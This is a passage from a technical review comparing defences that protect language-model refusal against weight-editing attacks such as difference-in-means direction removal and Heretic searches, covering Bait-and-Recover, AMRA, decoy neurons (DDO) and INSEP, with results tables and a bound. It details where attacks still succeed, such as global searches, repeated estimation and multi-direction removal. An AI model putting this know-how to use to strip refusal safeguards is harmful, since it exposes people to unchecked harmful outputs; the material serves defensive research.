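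A one-dimensional example shows the effect of gradient routing. Suppose the bait adds b to the stream and the recovery adapter subtracts v, so the error to be corrected is (b − v)², with b starting at 4 and v at 0. Ordinary training moves both numbers at the same rate until they meet at 2, which halves the bait's strength. With gradient routing, only v can move, so it rises to 4 and the stream recovers while the bait stays at full strength. Under ordinary training, the bait's own penalties would oppose the weakening, but they would then constantly conflict with correcting the error.

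### What the adapters do to the signal

A single pair of bait and recovery adapter protects only one layer, because the attacker can read the restored signal at the next layer. Gao and colleagues therefore trained the pairs in two passes. In Qwen3-4B, the first pass put baits at every odd-numbered layer from 15 to 33, each with its recovery adapter one layer later. The second put baits at the even-numbered layers from 14 to 34, which include all the layers where the first pass restored the signal. Within each pass, they trained each pair separately, then tuned neighbouring pairs together.

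The intended contrast was clearest in the first pass. On prompts held back from training, the baited layers kept 58% to 70% of their original Fisher ratio, while the layers after them kept 83% to 93%. For example, the ratio fell from 1.54 to 0.98 at layer 19, but only from 1.35 to 1.23 at layer 20.

The second pass used the model produced by the first pass as its reference, so "recovery" at an odd-numbered layer meant returning to a stream that already contained a bait. By the end, each layer from 14 to 34 kept 52% to 65% of the Fisher ratio it had in the undefended model. Layer 35, which received a recovery adapter but no bait of its own, kept 92% of the Fisher ratio it had after the first pass.

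Harmful and harmless prompts therefore remain partly separable throughout the defended band of layers. The bait weakens the estimate but does not remove the difference an attacker relies on. The Fisher ratio measures separation, not causal effect, so an attack would be needed to test whether the remaining difference still points towards something refusal depends on.

The choice of layers matters for the same reason. Gao and colleagues had 21 pairs to place in Gemma-3-12B. From layers 18 to 46, they chose 18 to 38, the 21 consecutive layers with the highest total Fisher ratio. This puts the baits where the signal is easiest to read, but it leaves the layers after 38 without baits.

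### What a search finds in the defended models

Gao and colleagues tested the defence with Heretic on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-12B. They ran 200 trials per attack and recorded the lowest refusal rate any trial reached on 100 harmful prompts, counting only edits that stayed within a given limit on KL divergence. A higher refusal rate means a stronger defence. Each cell below gives the undefended model's refusal rate, then the defended model's.

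| Model | KL ≤ 0.05 | KL ≤ 0.10 | KL ≤ 0.20 | KL ≤ 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 97% → 78% | 46% → 78% | 24% → 65% | 5% → 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% → 67% | 11% → 60% | 11% → 50% | 8% → 33% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 17% → 84% | 5% → 67% | 3% → 64% | 2% → 64% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12% → 82% | 3% → 82% | 2% → 82% | 0% → 59% |
| Average | 40.50% → 77.75% | 16.25% → 71.75% | 10.00% → 65.25% | 3.75% → 54.00% |

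At the main limit, 0.10, the defence raised the average refusal rate from 16.25% to 71.75%, and all four models improved. The best edit still left more than a quarter of harmful requests unrefused. Installing the defence's adapters changed the models' behaviour on general prompts by a KL divergence of 0.010 to 0.085, which is on the same scale as the limit.

Protection weakened as Gao and colleagues allowed larger edits, but most of it remained. At the loosest limit, 1.0, the undefended models refused almost nothing, while the defended ones refused 54% of requests on average, though defended Qwen3-8B refused only 33%. These figures may understate the defence, because an edit this large may also damage the model, and some of the attacker's successes could then be useless text. However, each figure is the attacker's best result from a fixed number of trials, and an attacker who runs more trials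 can only do as well or better.

The defence didn't help in every case. With edits limited to a KL divergence of 0.05, the search barely affected the undefended Qwen3-4B, which still refused 97% of requests, but it lowered the defended version's refusal rate to 78%. The same gap appeared at limits of 0.03 and 0.075. At 0.10, the undefended model's rate fell to 46%, while the defended model's stayed at 78%. For this model, a small difference in the limit determines whether the defence looks harmful or helpful. The average across the four models was less sensitive to the limit. At 0.075, the defence raised it from 34.25% to 71.75% despite the drop for Qwen3-4B, because the other three models each gained at least 45 points.

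Heretic can also search in two ways, either applying one direction throughout the model (a global search) or using a separate direction for each layer. The table pools the two and takes whichever was worse for the model. Separating them reveals another weak spot. These are the results at the limit of 0.10:

| Model | Global search | Separate direction per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46% → 78% | 94% → 81% |
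| Qwen3-8B | 11% → 60% | 99% → 88% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 5% → 67% | 22% → 82% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26% → 83% | 3% → 82% |

Adding baits made both Qwen models easier to attack with a separate direction per layer. On Qwen3-8B the disadvantage grew with larger edits, to 78% undefended against 53% defended at a limit of 1.0. At the main limit, an attacker would do better with a global search on either version, but the result shows that baits can create a weakness as well as remove one. One possible cause is that each recovery adapter depends on the particular distortion its bait produces, so an edit that disturbs the pair might disrupt refusal even if it misses the refusal direction. Gao and colleagues' figures aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

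Global search remained the more effective attack on three of the four defended models, and the two were nearly tied on Gemma-3-12B. Gao and colleagues regard this as the main remaining weakness. The reason may be that an attack with a separate direction for each layer has to use many distorted estimates, whereas a global attack needs only one estimate that works well enough at every layer.

The trained adapters reduced ordinary ability only slightly. Average accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points on a corrected version of MMLU and by about half a point on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Only Gemma-3-1B's IFEval score fell, from 57.3% to 53.4%, while the other three models matched or slightly beat their earlier scores. On these measures, the adapters did much less harm than AMRA did to Gemma-2-9B. But the two studies used different models and attacks, so comparing them doesn't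 show which defence protects better for a given loss of ability.

Independent evidence on Bait-and-Recover is lacking. Brugere and colleagues compared seven methods but list Bait-and-Recover among the defences that appeared too late to include. Gao and colleagues ran no comparison with earlier defences that alter a model's weights or internal representations, saying that those had been evaluated under other kinds of attack.

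### Estimators that the test left out

Heretic's default estimate is a difference in means, and the baits are built to distort that estimate. Gao and colleagues leave open whether the defence works against other estimators, and they name three that they did not test: geometric medians, principal component analysis (PCA) and linear discriminant analysis (LDA).

A geometric median is a centre point that extreme values shift less than they shift an average, so it might resist a bait that works by moving the activations of a few prompts a long way. PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, whether or not that variation separates harmful from harmless prompts. LDA is the most direct challenge of the three, because it looks for the direction with the highest Fisher ratio.

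A bait that lowers the Fisher ratio along the difference in means may leave it high along other directions. Suppose that refusal depends on the first of two coordinates, along which the two groups' means differ by 1 and each group has a variance of 0.01. A bait adds a difference of 3 along the second coordinate, with a variance of 4 in each group. The difference in means is now (1, 3), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with the first coordinate, and the Fisher ratio along it is about 1.4. The ratio along the first coordinate is still 50, so LDA would pick almost exactly that direction.

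LDA would have its own problems in a real model. Brugere and colleagues point out that when activations have more dimensions than there are prompts in the sample, some direction always separates the two groups perfectly. A direction found that way may reflect only accidents of the sample. An attacker with a few hundred prompts and a stream of several thousand dimensions would face this problem, and would still need to check whether removing the direction affected refusal. The example shows why success against one estimator is weak evidence of success against the others, but it is not a prediction that LDA would break Bait-and-Recover.

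### What the later layers still need

AMRA and Bait-and-Recover can change the form of the refusal signal but cannot delete it, because the defended model's later layers must still be able to use it.

In AMRA, the signal's new form is a set of aliases. The attacker's old estimate misses them, but they appear in the stream whenever the model processes a harmful prompt, and the edited writers and corrected readers both use them. AMRA therefore hides the signal from an attacker who relies on the old estimate, but an attacker who makes one new estimate may capture enough of the aliases to find it. Truong's single attack tested this only in part.

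Bait-and-Recover leaves the information less exposed, since no simple replacement vector has to exist. But the recovery adapter has to restore the original signal using only the residual stream that the baited layer passes on. An attacker who holds the weights can read that same stream in full.

The attacker may still find the signal harder to extract than the recovery layer does. The attention part of that layer can combine information from every earlier token, whereas the attacks in these studies average activations at the last token alone. The MLP part can also respond to combinations of features that don't show up in an average. The recovery adapter has been trained on the exact distortion it must undo, which the attacker doesn't know at the start. These differences can explain why a difference in means fails on a model that still refuses reliably, but they all concern how the attacker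 estimates the signal. The attacker could read more tokens or fit a more flexible estimator, and neither study measured how much of the signal either change would recover.

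## Can a planted decoy draw the attacker's estimate away?

AMRA and Bait-and-Recover disguise the refusal signal, while Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), which Muhamed and colleagues published in September 2026, adds a second, stronger signal that also appears mainly on harmful prompts. An attacker who averages activations then gets a direction that points mostly along the added signal. Removing that direction should do little damage to refusal, because refusal doesn't depend on the added signal.

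### How a decoy neuron works

DDO places its decoys in the MLP part of a layer, which consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron turns the incoming vector x into a single number and adds that multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. In most of the models in the study, a neuron adds

silu(g·x) · (p·x) · w

where g, p and w are its gate, up and down weights. The function silu(z) equals zσ(z), and σ(z) rises from 0 to 1 as z goes from very negative to very positive. The neuron reads through g and p and writes through w.

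The defender first estimates the refusal direction r̂ at each chosen layer, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. Next, the defender picks the neurons with the shortest down weights, since these contribute least to the stream, and gives them new weights: g = βr̂, p = r̂ and w = su. Here β and s are positive gains, and u is a decoy direction perpendicular to r̂. If a = r̂·x is the refusal coordinate, meaning how far the input extends along r̂, the neuron now adds

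s β a² σ(βa) u

For large positive a, σ(βa) is close to 1, so the decoy grows roughly as βa². For negative a it almost vanishes. For Llama 3 8B, Muhamed and colleagues used β = 1.30 and s = 0.46, which give these decoy sizes for four made-up values of a:

| Refusal coordinate a | Size of the decoy |
|---|---|
| −4 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 9.5 |

When the coordinate along the refusal direction r̂ rises from 1 to 4, the decoy becomes about 20 times as large, so it can separate harmful from harmless prompts more widely than the refusal signal that triggers it. Suppose harmful prompts average 4 along r̂ and harmless ones average 1. If we ignore the rescaling that the model applies before the MLP, the two groups differ by 3 along r̂ and by about 9 along the decoy direction. The difference in means then has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with r̂.

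The basic version for Llama 3 8B edits one neuron in each layer from 6 to 14. The edits become part of the weights, so the defended model runs at its usual speed on standard software.

Overwriting a neuron destroys its original function. DDO can instead add the new weights to the old ones, which preserves that function but makes the decoy weaker and less clean. Neither mode works on every model. After direction removal, Mistral 7B answered 42% of harmful requests with overwritten neurons and none with added weights, while GLM-4 9B answered 2% with overwritten neurons and 48% with added weights. Overwriting made Gemma 2 9B incoherent. Muhamed and colleagues found no simple rule that predicts the better mode, so they tried both on every model.

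### Training the decoy directions

The decoy directions start out random, and DDO then adjusts them by gradient descent without changing any other weights. It minimises

L = L_refuse + L_retain + λ_conf L_confusion + L_refusal-score

where λ_conf sets the weight of the third term (1.12 for Llama 3 8B). The terms are:

- L_refuse, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to a refusal after a harmful prompt.
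- L_retain, the KL divergence between the defended and original models on harmless prompts. It discourages changes to ordinary behaviour.
- L_confusion, which comes from a simulated attack. The training program estimates the difference in means on the current defended weights, removes it, and measures the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after the removal. The term is zero if the attack changes nothing.
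- L_refusal-score, which compares the model's scores for the first token of its response. It is zero if the best refusal token ("I", "Sorry" or "cannot") scores at least as high as the best compliance token ("Sure" or "Here"), and otherwise equals the gap. With 5 for "Sorry" and 7 for "Sure" as the best scores, the penalty is 2.

The last term prevents the model from keeping the penalties low by beginning with "Sure" and turning to a refusal halfway through the sentence. Since each token influences the next, a response that begins this way can easily continue into full compliance.

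After each training step, DDO makes the decoy directions perpendicular to r̂ again, and to one another within each layer.

### Why decoys belong upstream

A decoy has to mislead the attacker without disturbing the layers that produce refusal. Muhamed and colleagues located these layers by removing the estimated direction from one layer at a time and giving the model 16 harmful prompts. They counted a layer as causal if refusal dropped by more than 10%, which means at least two of the 16 responses changed. They define the causal refusal zone as the span from the first causal layer to the last.

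Decoys written before this zone stay in the residual stream and distort the attacker's estimates inside it, but writing them within the zone can interfere with refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, decoys inside the zone lowered the refusal rate from 93% to 68% before any attack, while decoys upstream left it at 93%. GLM-4 9B showed the same pattern, with a refusal rate of 72% when the decoys were inside the zone and 96% when they were upstream.

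Decoy placement also affected resistance to attack. After direction removal, Qwen3 8B answered 80% of harmful requests when its decoys were inside the zone and 35% when they were upstream. Both figures come from one version of the attack and one automated judge. The 35% is far above the 8.0% in the main results for this model, which average four versions and three judges, so the comparison between placements is more informative than either figure alone.

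"Upstream" describes the decoys' position only loosely in some models. Llama 3 8B's zone runs from layer 8 to layer 31, so most of its decoys, at layers 6 to 14, are inside it. Mistral 7B's zone begins at layer 2, leaving almost no room before it. Even with the better placement, Mistral's refusal rate without an attack fell from 58% to 18%. That measurement relied on stock refusal phrases. In a separate test, the three judges found that the defended model complied with only 5.7% of direct harmful requests, so many of its responses were apparently neither standard refusals nor useful help.

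### How much of the refusal direction can an attacker capture?

Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on the overlap between the attacker's directions and the directions that refusal depends on. The overlap is 0 when the two sets are perpendicular and 1 when they share a direction.

The theorem covers attackers who collect contrasts, each the difference between a harmful and a harmless activation, and arrange them as the columns of a matrix C. The attacker removes the k perpendicular directions along which the contrasts are strongest. The strength along the i-th strongest direction is the i-th largest singular value of C, written σ_i(C). In the standard attack, C has a single column, the difference in means, and k is 1.

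C can be split into the part that comes from the decoys and a remainder S, which contains everything else, including the refusal signal. The bound is

overlap ≤ ρ_R / (σ_k − ρ)

- σ_k is the kth largest singular value of the decoy part.
- ρ is the largest singular value of the remainder S.
- ρ_R is the largest singular value of the part of S that lies along the refusal directions.

The bound requires σ_k to be larger than ρ. The decoy directions must also be perpendicular to one another and to every direction that refusal depends on.

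The proof has three steps. First, each direction the attacker picks is a weighted combination of the contrasts, divided by that direction's strength, so its refusal component is at most the refusal content of C divided by that strength. This limit is loosest for the weakest chosen direction, which has strength σ_k(C). Second, the decoys have no refusal component, so all the refusal content of C comes from S and is at most ρ_R. Third, adding S to the decoys lowers their kth singular value by at most ρ, so σ_k(C) is at least σ_k − ρ. Dividing ρ_R by σ_k − ρ gives the bound.

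To see how the number of removed directions matters, suppose that ρ_R = 1, ρ = 2 and the defender has a decoy energy of 12. Energy here means the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so those squares can add up to at most 144. To make the kth singular value as large as possible, the defender splits the energy evenly over k patterns of decoy response, each with strength 12/√k:

- Against one removed direction, σ_1 is 12 and the bound is 1/(12 − 2) = 0.1.
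- Against four, σ_4 is 6 and the bound is 1/(6 − 2) = 0.25.
- Against sixteen, σ_16 is 3 and the bound is 1/(3 − 2) = 1. An overlap can never exceed 1 anyway, so this guarantees no protection.

The defender must choose one split before release and cannot adjust it to the attack. In the next table, a dash means that σ_k is zero and the theorem gives no bound.

| Energy divided over | One direction removed | Four removed | Sixteen removed |
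|---|---|---|---|
| One pattern | 0.1 | – | – |
| Four patterns | 0.25 | 0.25 | – |
| Sixteen patterns | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Preparing for four directions therefore weakens the guarantee against one. Preparing for sixteen with this much energy leaves no useful guarantee at all.

### What the bound leaves out

The theorem covers one fixed estimate. If the attacker removes some directions and estimates again, the contrasts change and the original bound no longer applies. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge this, and in their tests repeated rounds eventually restored much of the compliance.

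DDO also doesn't fully enforce the requirement about perpendicular directions. It keeps the decoys perpendicular to its own estimate, r̂, but refusal may depend on other directions too, as Wollschläger and colleagues found. Because the decoys are strong, even a small overlap with one of those directions can matter. A decoy of strength 12 with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to another refusal direction adds 1.2 units of refusal signal to the contrasts, more than the 1 unit in the example above. The bound for one removed direction could then rise from 0.1 to about 0.22.

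Refusal may not survive even if the attacker's direction overlaps with it only slightly. In the earlier example, the harmful average is (4, 9.5) and the harmless average is (1, 0.5), with the refusal coordinate first and the decoy second. The attacker's direction is (0.32, 0.95), so its overlap with refusal is 0.32. Removing it moves both averages to (0.75, −0.25), which eliminates the gap of 3 along the refusal direction as well as the decoy gap. A stronger decoy would not prevent this, because removing a difference in means always makes the two averages equal where the attacker measured them.

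For DDO to work, the attacked model must therefore process activations that differ from the ones the attacker measured. This could happen, for example, if the attack suppresses both signals at an early layer and a later layer then writes a new refusal signal using information from other tokens. The upstream decoy neurons have already run, so the new signal has no decoy and is (4, 0). Removing the attacker's saved direction now leaves (3.6, −1.2), which keeps 90% of the refusal coordinate. This would also explain why upstream decoys work better, but Muhamed and colleagues report no measurements that follow the signal through an attacked model, so the explanation is an inference from the design. To relate overlap to behaviour, they assume that compliance rises by at most a fixed multiple of the overlap.

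### Results against the standard attack

In the standard test, the attacker computes a new difference in means at every layer of the defended model and removes all of these directions together. Muhamed and colleagues ran four versions, combining two sets of harmful requests with two choices of where in each layer to remove the directions. Three automated judges scored the responses. Averaged over versions and judges, DDO reduced Llama 3 8B's attack success rate from 85.1% to 1.8%, and the rate did not exceed 4.4% in any version.

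The same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time on all six model families. Each table cell gives the undefended model's result, then the defended model's. The last column gives the share of requests the model fully answered in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Harmful requests answered after removal | Harmful requests answered without an attack | XSTest requests answered |
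|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 85.1% → 1.8% | 3.8% → 0.4% | 94.8% → 91.6% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 84.9% → 5.0% | 27.0% → 5.0% | 98.0% → 93.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.7% → 8.0% | 8.5% → 6.2% | 94.8% → 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.5% → 0.0% | 1.3% → 2.1% | 80.4% → 83.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.3% → 0.0% | 40.6% → 5.7% | 94.0% → 92.0% |
| GLM-4 9B | 87.0% → 2.0% | 26.1% → 0.3% | 96.8% → 90.8% |

In their conference abstract, Muhamed and colleagues say the reduction was from over 85% to under 10%. That overstates the starting point for Gemma 2, which was 66.5%, but the other five models started at roughly 85% or higher. Seven more models, with up to 24 billion parameters, also ended between 1% and 8%, although only one judge scored them.

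The defense modestly reduced ordinary performance. Llama 3 8B's MMLU score fell from 68.1 to 66.8, and its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point rating of conversation quality, fell from 7.89 to 7.38. The defended model also refused slightly more harmless requests. Muhamed and colleagues fixed this by estimating a direction for mistaken refusals and projecting it out of the weights, much as an attacker would remove the refusal direction. This raised the XSTest score to 99.2% and reduced attack success to 1.0%.

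Some of the low attack rates are harder to interpret. Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B answered fewer harmful requests after the attack than before it, even though the attack removes refusal. The removal may have damaged their answers, or the different sets of requests may account for part of the gap. For Llama 3 8B, there is some evidence against damage. A version with more varied decoys scored 7.67 on MT-Bench before removal and 7.96 after one round. For the other five families, Muhamed and colleagues report conversation quality only for unattacked models.

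These results also depend on tuning. For each main model, the search covered 15 settings in each of two modes and selected mainly by attack success on a separate validation set. At two minutes per run, the 30 settings take about an hour before any evaluation, which is still no longer than the fastest trained defence takes for a single setting. DDO has had no outside test yet, because Brugere and colleagues ran their benchmark before it appeared.

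### Which parts of the defence matter

Muhamed and colleagues removed or replaced one part of DDO at a time on Llama 3 8B and repeated the standard attack:

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.1% |
| Random decoy directions, no training | 72.3% |
| Without L_confusion | 43.2% |
| Without L_refusal-score | 41.8% |
| Without L_retain | 22.4% |
| New weights added to the old ones instead of replacing them | 16.5% |
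| Random neurons instead of those with the shortest down weights | 15.3% |
| Full DDO | 1.8% |

Random decoys are already perpendicular to the estimated refusal direction but did poorly, so being perpendicular isn't enough. The training has to find decoys that keep the attack from changing the model's output. Leaving out L_refusal-score did about as much harm as leaving out L_confusion, which suggests that the loophole of starting with "Sure" was a real problem. The comparison doesn't include a version without L_refuse, so that term's contribution is unknown.

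Random decoys did better in a second comparison, which used settings tuned for each model, a single judge and one version of the attack. Attack success with random decoys was 42% on Llama 3 8B and 53% on GLM-4 9B, but 2% on Yi 1.5 9B, below the 5.0% for trained decoys in the main results. Training the directions therefore seems essential for some models and unnecessary for others.

L_confusion is important to DDO's defence, and it simulates the same kind of attack that the standard test uses. The 1.8% therefore measures DDO's strength against an attack it had trained on, although the test prompts were new. Attack success stayed between 6% and 12%, with no upward trend, as the number of prompts in each group rose from 32 to 1,024. This indicates that the decoy shifts the average itself and that the protection doesn't come from sampling noise. An automated edit search, which the training doesn't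 simulate, reached 18% attack success.

### Removing several directions at once

An attacker who suspects a decoy can remove several directions together, hoping that refusal lies in one of the weaker ones. In basic DDO, every edited neuron in a layer reads the same refusal coordinate, so all the decoys in that layer grow and shrink together. Adding more decoy directions strengthens this shared pattern but hardly creates a second one. In a version with one decoy neuron per layer, the largest singular value of the decoy response was 158.8 and the next was 0.17. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing for this version beyond the first direction.

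Muhamed and colleagues tried to fix this with diversified readers. They divide the decoy neurons into K groups and tilt each group's reading direction away from r̂ by a different small random amount, so the groups respond differently to different prompts. With K = 4, this raised the second singular value from 2.33 to 5.59 but lowered the first from 339.0 to 82.6. One pattern still dominated, and the total energy fell sharply. The theoretical trade-off assumes that the defender divides a fixed amount of energy, so this experiment does not test it cleanly.

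The paper has two sets of results for this kind of attack, both on Llama 3 8B with the same judge, LlamaGuard-2. One tests basic DDO with a single reader. It uses requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and removes the directions at three points in each layer: the layer's input, the attention output and the MLP output. The other tests separately trained models with one, two, four or eight decoy neurons per layer, each with its own tilted reader. Muhamed and colleagues don't state the benchmark or the removal points for this second set. All figures are attack success rates:

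| Directions removed | Basic DDO, single reader | K = 1, tilted reader | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10% | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| 2 | 16% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 21% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 8 | 29% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| 16 | 39% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 32 | 79% | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Attack success against basic DDO rises from 4% when the attacker removes one direction to 39% for sixteen and 79% for 32, almost the same as the undefended model's 80%. This fits the theorem, which implies that a single strong pattern protects mainly against the removal of a single direction. Protection declines gradually because the bound sets only a worst case.

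The K = 1 model also has one decoy neuron per layer, but its attack success at sixteen directions is 5%, compared with 39% for basic DDO. Removing a second direction raised attack success from 4% to 16% on basic DDO but lowered it from 10% to 1% on the K = 1 model. The tilted reader and the separate training could explain part of the difference, as could a different benchmark or different removal points. Muhamed and colleagues cite both results without reconciling them.

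The 39% is the safer figure for judging the defence, because its settings are known and the undefended model's 80% shows that direction removal works under them. The second set has no undefended model for comparison, so the attack may have been weak. Removing many directions can also damage a model's answers, which would lower the attack success rate even if the decoys had no effect. Neither set includes a measure of text quality after the attack.

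The same gaps make the benefit of diversified readers uncertain. After one direction is removed, attacks succeed 27% of the time at K = 4, compared with 10% at K = 1. After sixteen are removed, attack success is only slightly lower at K = 4, at 2% compared with 5%. K = 8 breaks this pattern twice, with a smaller increase in attack success when one direction is removed and a worse result when eight are. Elsewhere in the paper, a separate version with eight diversified readers allowed 0.1% attack success in the standard test, compared with 1.8% for basic DDO. More varied decoys therefore don't always weaken protection against the simplest attack, perhaps because a defender can also increase the decoys' total energy. The version with eight diversified readers scored 64.7 on MMLU, about two points below basic DDO.

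## Can harmful and harmless prompts be made to look alike along the estimated direction?

INSEP (short for "inseparability"), which Brugere and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase published in November 2026, is designed to leave the attacker almost no signal to find, whereas a decoy provides a strong signal to remove. It fine-tunes a model until harmful and harmless prompts give similar readings along the difference in means, while training the model to keep refusing and answering as before. An attacker can still subtract one average from the other and get a vector, but removing that vector should have little effect on refusal.

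### Why a defender cannot simply erase the difference

Linear concept erasure would hide the refusal direction, but it would also remove refusal itself. Researchers mostly use it to stop a system from relying on an attribute such as gender. *Null It Out* (2020) describes one such method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to detect the attribute, projects the data to remove the classifier's direction, and then trains a new classifier on what remains. One round is often not enough, because several directions can each carry part of the same information.

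*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection along the difference between the group averages. The single projection hid the attribute about as well and disturbed the rest of the data less. *LEACE* (2023) explains why by proving that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the groups have the same mean. This holds for average error under any convex error function. When the means are equal, the groups' average readings are also equal along every direction. The paper's method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), equalises the means while changing the data as little as possible.

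Abliteration also projects out a difference in means, so it is close to erasure methods such as LEACE. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two edits are identical when the activations have zero mean, equal variance in every direction, and no correlation between directions. A defender who used LEACE to erase the difference between harmful and harmless prompts would therefore change the model in much the same way as an attacker using abliteration.

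INSEP uses training to shrink the same difference gradually, and penalises the model whenever its refusals weaken. Unlike deleting the difference in one step, this lets the network find another way to refuse as the difference shrinks.

### The separability ratio

INSEP reduces the same Fisher ratio as Bait-and-Recover, which is the squared gap between the average readings for harmful and harmless prompts, divided by the sum of the two groups' variances. INSEP measures this ratio, d, along the difference in means. Halving every activation divides both the squared gap and the variances by four, so scaling down all the activations together doesn't lower the ratio.

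Brugere and colleagues followed the ratio's ingredients during training at layer 8 of Llama-3.2-1B. The averages started 2.13 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.39 within the groups. After the usual 150 training steps, the averages were 0.09 apart and the standard deviation was 1.33. Using the same spread for both groups gives

before: 2.13² / (2 × 0.39²) = 4.54 / 0.304 ≈ 15

after: 0.09² / (2 × 1.33²) = 0.0081 / 3.54 ≈ 0.002

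The gap narrowed by a factor of about 24, and the spread more than tripled. Most of the narrowing happened within the first 25 steps, when the gap fell to 0.68 and the spread barely changed. The later figures are averages over four training runs that differed considerably, especially in the spread.

Bait-and-Recover reduced the ratio much less, leaving 52% to 65% of the original at the layers it defended. The two studies used different models and prompts, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

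### How the training works

At each step, the training program draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. An adversary, which is a selection procedure and not a second model, picks the 64 from each group that are easiest to tell apart. The model then trains on the selected prompts.

The adversary first whitens the activations, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. It then finds the axis along which the harmful prompts lie farthest from the harmless average and sorts each group by its readings on that axis. The best selection from each group is always an unbroken run in this order. Suppose the chosen harmless prompts have readings of 0 and 1, and the adversary wants two of four harmful prompts with readings of 2, 5, 6 and 10. Choosing 5 and 6 gives a ratio of squared gap between the averages to summed variance of 25/0.5 = 50. Choosing 6 and 10 widens the gap but gives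 only 56.25/4.25, or about 13, because those readings are farther apart. When the adversary selects 64 of the 128 prompts in each group, there are 65 possible runs per group, so it needs to check only 4,225 pairs. Trying every subset would mean about 10³⁷ choices per group.

The program then estimates the difference in means on the selected prompts, as an attacker would, and adjusts the model to reduce

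L = λ_d · d/d₀ + λ_r R + λ_c C + λ_p P

The default weights λ_d, λ_r, λ_c and λ_p are 4, 4, 2 and 2, and the terms are:

- d/d₀, the separability ratio divided by its value before training. By default, each step uses the layer where the ratio is highest.
- R, the refusal term, which rises if the model becomes less likely to produce the refusals that the original model gave to harmful prompts.
- C, the compliance term, which does the same for the original model's answers to harmless prompts.
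- P, the prefill term, which rises if the model fails to refuse after the program has started its response with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is". The program draws these openings from a pool of 86.

R and C exclude any prompt that the original model handled wrongly, so the training doesn't teach that model's mistakes or add refusals it lacked.

The harmful training prompts come from three public benchmarks. Brugere and colleagues expanded this pool from 1,627 to 5,056 prompts by paraphrasing prompts and by translating them into Chinese, Arabic or Japanese and back. The harmless prompts come from Alpaca, a large set of everyday instructions. Training freezes the original weights and updates only a low-rank adapter on the matrices that write to the residual stream.

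### How much of the protection comes from separability

To test what each part of INSEP contributes, Brugere and colleagues retrained it on Qwen2.5-7B with one part removed or replaced at a time. They gave each version a composite score from 0 to 1, which is the product of three numbers: one minus the average harm score over five attacks, the worst of three measures of response quality, and the share of the original MMLU score that the model kept. The quality measures are coherence, directness (whether a response addresses the question) and the share of harmless requests the model doesn't refuse. The last four columns give harm scores, where lower is safer.

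| Version | Composite | Difference-in-means removal | Affine concept editing | Self-organising map | Heretic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | .471 | .801 | .576 | .197 | .847 |
| Full INSEP | .878 | .052 | .053 | .076 | .076 |
| Random choice of prompts and layer | .856 | .110 | .061 | .082 | .066 |
| No refusal term | .798 | .263 | .065 | .113 | .156 |
| No prefill term | .774 | .270 | .141 | .129 | .181 |
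| No separability term | .705 | .381 | .037 | .391 | .439 |
| No separability term, random choice | .692 | .430 | .042 | .448 | .381 |
| No compliance term | .486 | .030 | .035 | .015 | .063 |

Among the versions that still worked as chat models, dropping the separability term raised harm scores the most, from .052 to .381 after the standard removal and from .076 to .439 after a Heretic search. The version without the compliance term had lower harm scores than full INSEP, but only because the model became incoherent or refused harmless requests.

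The separability term accounts for only part of INSEP's protection. Without it, the composite was still .705, compared with .471 for the undefended model, so the other three terms alone produced more than half of the total gain. Against affine concept editing, those three terms were enough. They may work by making refusal depend less on the first few words of a response, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

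The adversary seems to matter less than the separability term, for which it selects prompts. Replacing it with random selection lowered the composite score by only .022. Brugere and colleagues suggest that the adversary still has some effect when the separability weight is zero, but in their published algorithm the selected prompts enter only the separability term. The two versions without that term scored .705 and .692, a difference that is smaller than the standard error on the second score and could be chance.

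Another experiment raises the same doubt about how protection relates to the measured ratio. It tested a version of INSEP that edits a layer only while its separability exceeds that of the same prompts with randomly shuffled labels, and stops training when no layer does. This version performed about as well as ordinary INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B but considerably worse on Mistral-7B, where training stopped after 68 to 107 steps on average. On Mistral, the steps ordinary INSEP takes after the ratio reaches the noise level apparently still help. Those steps also include more refusal training, so the result doesn't show whether the benefit came from that training or from the further edits to the layers.

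### What the attacker's estimate still contains

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt has a higher reading along a direction than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation between the two groups, and 0.5 means none. If two harmful prompts have readings of 2.8 and 8.6 and two harmless ones have readings of 2.6 and 3.0, the harmful prompt has the higher reading in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

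On new prompts, training reduced the AUC along the estimated direction at layer 8 of Llama-3.2-1B from .997 to .488. In other tests of the same model by Brugere and colleagues, the AUC after training was somewhat higher, at .533, .556 and .594 in three training runs and an average of .584 over four. All these values are close to chance, but .488 is the most favourable.

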